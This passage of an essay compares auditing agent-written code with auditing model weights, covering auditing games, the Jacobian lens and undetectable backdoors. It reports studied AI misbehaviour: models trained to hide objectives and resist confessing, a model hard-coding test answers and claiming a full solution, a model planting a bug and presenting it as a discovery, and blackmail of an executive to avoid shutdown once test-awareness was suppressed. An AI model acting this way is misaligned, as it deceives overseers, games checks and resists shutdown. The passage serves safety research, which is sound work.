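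Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a system's internal parts to things in the world, such as by showing that one part of a network responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a diagram is to remove the labels and work out what each node stands for, and he thinks people are no better at that than at interpreting networks. A node labelled "tree" may not track trees, and McDermott gave a similar warning about the names of programs. Wentworth sees an advantage in networks, because their lack of labels makes it obvious that nobody understands them.

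His argument concerns logical and probabilistic models, and only part of it carries over to agent-written code. The name `craftAcaciaAxe` is decorative, since a programmer could change it throughout the library without affecting what the code does. But changing `bot.dig` or the name of an item would break the program, because Mineflayer and Minecraft recognise only the original names. A reader who removed every decorative name from `craftWoodenPlanks` could therefore still see that it looks for logs and uses the game's command for crafting planks. In code that controls a computer instead of a game, file paths, web addresses and system commands serve the same purpose. A language model has such externally fixed labels only at its text input and output, and the many layers of arithmetic in between are unlabelled.

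Code loses this advantage as it gets further from outside operations. Suppose an agent writes a function that adds up twelve measurements, each multiplied by a number found through trial and error, and calls the total `danger`. A reader could check the addition but would have to test the function to learn whether the total is related to danger.

Several people who replied to Wentworth partly agreed with him. One suggested that a system whose parts each do a job that people have defined could grow larger before going badly wrong than a system trained as a whole. Wentworth accepted that the first kind would be more interpretable for a given size, but maintained that the central problem was the same for both. He and the commenter agreed that the difference was mostly one of degree, and the commenter wasn't sure it was large.

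Another commenter thought the title too strong, because one approach may need far fewer parts than the other. A model with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but models with a trillion and a quadrillion are both uninterpretable, so the difference between them hardly matters. A difference of degree can decide whether a review happens, because a developer will probably review a version of a skill that takes an hour to understand but not one that takes a thousand hours.

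A third reply was that structure helps even when nobody can interpret the contents. If a system can reach its answers only by a known procedure, it has less room for dangerous computations and an inspector has less to examine. Wentworth called this a decent argument and said he partly accepted it. The argument for limiting a Minecraft agent to 47 audited commands is similar, because it also doesn't require anyone to understand the model that chooses between them.

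The commenters also disagreed about whether readable systems can become very large. One, who works on probabilistic programming, pointed to the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and an epidemic simulator called GLEAMviz. No one person fully understands any of them, but he considered them far more interpretable than learned networks. Another commenter replied that a program with general intelligence might be a billion times more complicated than today's small examples of learned programs, and that nobody knows how to put English labels on things like a great mathematician's intuitions. People also designed Unity and RenderMan and chose what each part was for.

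Agent-written code falls somewhere in between. No person decided what Voyager's functions should be, but GPT-4, which writes them, learned from human programs and divides work into pieces that people recognise. It can also label everything it writes with almost no effort, which the commenters didn't expect of a system that learns for itself. This shifts the problem from missing labels towards wrong ones.

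### Whether the subject or the network causes the difficulty

A network may be hard to understand because of what it has learned, regardless of whether that knowledge is stored as weights or code. Networks trained on images tend to learn detectors for lines and curves and combine them into detectors for eyes and faces, and researchers have traced some of these steps. Text can be about anything, so a system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 has to represent a great deal of the world. If this argument is right, a program with the same ability would be about as hard to understand as the network.

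But the form of network weights probably adds difficulties of its own. A network can represent several unrelated concepts with overlapping sets of neurons, and the dense connections between its layers make it hard to show that one part doesn't affect another. A well-organised program could instead store in one place the fact that penguins live in Antarctica. A programmer who changed the entry to Canada would change every answer and poem that relied on it, and could search for those uses beforehand. Although the program might be enormous, a reader with a particular question would know where to look.

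Nobody knows whether such a program could match a language model. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For decades, chess programs judged positions using rules that people wrote. These programs played well, but developers eventually replaced the rules with neural networks, which judged positions better. Even if a readable equivalent of a network exists, people might not be able to find it. Some networks can be converted exactly into decision trees, for example, but the trees can be far too large to read.

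These arguments matter less for today's skill libraries, which mostly hold procedures short enough to write down. When a task needs judgement, the program tends to call a language model, so the hard part stays in the weights, which is one reason the libraries look so clear. Code is the better place for a skill that fits into a few dozen lines, but that doesn't mean a developer could move the rest of the agent's abilities into code and still read it.

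### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers can now find some things in a network, and they test their methods with auditing games. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. This is like planting flaws in code to measure how well a reviewer finds them.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model on the idea that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have exploitable biases. These included preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The game compared black-box access, which lets auditors only send the model text and read its output, with white-box access, which also lets them examine its internal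 workings. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. This shows that people can find a hidden objective in a network, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate or how much each kind of access helps.

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat the auditing game without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model to an agent that could talk to it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the model's objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the objective. These figures may be too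 high, because the researchers had also used this game while developing the agent.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger test. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten allowed guesses was right.

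The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the network. It had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. White-box tools, which do look inside the network, raised the success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

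All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. The models may also have been unusually easy to audit, because training on a single narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces. Both problems make these success rates hard to compare with those for code review.

One planted behaviour shows the difference between the two kinds of inspection more directly. When given impossible programming problems, the model wrote the expected test answers into its code and presented the result as a full solution. A white-box tool found patterns linked to "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a good clue, but the agents still missed the behaviour because they followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding. A person reading the model's code would see the test inputs listed with their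 answers, but only after the model had written it, whereas the auditor of the weights was looking for a tendency that the model might not have shown yet.

### Reading words from a model's internal activity

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that makes a model's internal activity easier to read. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. The lens translates an activation into words the model is inclined to use, immediately or later.

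The researchers first measure how a small change to the activation *h* at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, both at that point in the text and afterwards. They average this effect over a thousand varied texts, which gives a matrix *J* for the layer. The average matters because it separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular text. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own last step, which turns activations into scores for words:

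scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the matrix the model uses to score words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the most probable words.

These words can reveal an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a model that was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the lens but in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This showed that the model was using the pattern, which a reader couldn't have established from the list of words alone.

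The lens also showed "ERROR" when a Claude model read a program with a bug that nobody had mentioned. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to validate credit card numbers, to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. They made its answers begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent, while the lens showed almost none of them in a comparison model without that training. The signal was weaker when they averaged over the first twenty pieces of text the model generated itself.

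They also tried the lens on the model from the 2025 auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even on unrelated questions, but never did in a comparison model. The researchers knew which two words to count because they already knew the hidden objective. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen those two words in a list of mostly ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant", and might have missed them.

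The same word can appear for different reasons. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared in the model that had learned to cheat, but also when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that some search results were fabricated. A programmer may also have a good reason to ask for fake data, such as testing a payment form. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another. Even if the comparison model had raised no false alarms in 40 requests, the true rate could still be about 7% of functions.

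Gurnee and colleagues list other limits of the lens. It can name only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, they can't interpret some of its lists, and well-practised behaviour can bypass the activity that the lens reads. They don't claim that monitoring this activity is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. Most of the work is Anthropic's research on its own models, though Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open model.

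Developers already use such methods before releasing models. Anthropic tried three interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour, according to its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists internal features that the company associated with risky code, backdoors and avoiding suspicion. A feature for backdoors could be active because the model is writing one or because it has noticed one, so these labels need testing just as function names do.

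*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything that never reaches the text. That is a good reason to look inside the model as well. The paper also objects that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. AI code reviewers have a similar problem when they are closely related to the model that wrote the code.

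### The same operation on code and on weights

The table compares what an inspector can do with a stored function and with a large language model.

| Operation | Stored code | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read a part | A person can read it directly, though they may misjudge what it does | A person needs special tools, and has to test what each part represents |
| Search for a dangerous call | A text search finds every direct call in seconds | There is no list of calls to search, only activity on the inputs that someone tries |
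| Run a part alone | Often easy, if the tester supplies the right surroundings | Possible, but the part needs realistic activity from the rest of the network |
| Compare versions | Shows exactly which lines changed | Shows which numbers changed, but usually not what the change means |
| Remove a part | Exact, and any function that depended on it can be found | Possible for some patterns, with side effects that are hard to foresee |
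| Prove a property | Practical for some functions with a clear specification | Nobody has done this for the general behaviour of a large language model |
| Predict behaviour in new situations | Possible when the code makes the decision | Mostly requires running the model, with some clues from its activity |

Code is easier to inspect than network weights in nearly every way, though the advantage is sometimes smaller. Comparing two versions of a model, for example, is becoming more informative. In work by Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. It identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. Comparing two versions of `craftIronPickaxe`, however, would show the changed line itself.

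Removing code is precise but may achieve little. A developer who deletes `clearArea` can be sure that no later program will call it, but GPT-4 can write the same function again, just as it wrote most of what Voyager needed in the test without a library. Removing the relevant ability from the weights would prevent this, if it worked. But it is hard to remove only that ability, because the patterns that the lens reads serve many purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these patterns as a group, the model still wrote fluently but could barely do any multi-step reasoning.

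The difference between inspecting code and inspecting weights may be greatest for backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection would detect. Code can also hide a trigger, for example by storing a secret password only in scrambled form, but a reader can still see that the function checks for a password and ask why. A developer can also reject any function that is too obscure to follow, whereas applying that rule to weights would mean rejecting every large model.

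### What weights show that code can't

A reviewer usually can't tell from a function's code whether a flaw in it was deliberate, but the model's internal activity while writing it could give a clue. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's code. It failed, and turned to inserting a bug that it could present as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would "add" the bug, before its text contained any word related to deception. Someone who read only the altered code might have found the bug without suspecting that the model had put it there.

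Inspecting weights can also provide evidence about what an agent will do next. Trial runs can mislead an auditor if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated that the scenario was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "scenario". The model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 of 180). It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour. But an auditor who had seen only the original runs would have underestimated the risk.

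Only someone who can examine the network can get this kind of evidence. Many developers, including Voyager's, can't because they use another company's model. They can read every function their agent stores, while the model's provider can study the weights but may never see those functions. Developers who choose an open model can inspect both the code and the weights, if they have the expertise.

If a developer can store a skill either as code or in network weights, code is usually the better choice for inspection, provided that the skill is short and its effects depend on operations that a reader can recognise. When an agent already combines a code library with a model, inspecting each gives different information. Reading `clearArea` shows that the function can destroy a house, while studying the model may help to show whether it would call the function in a village or write a similar one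 after somebody had deleted it.
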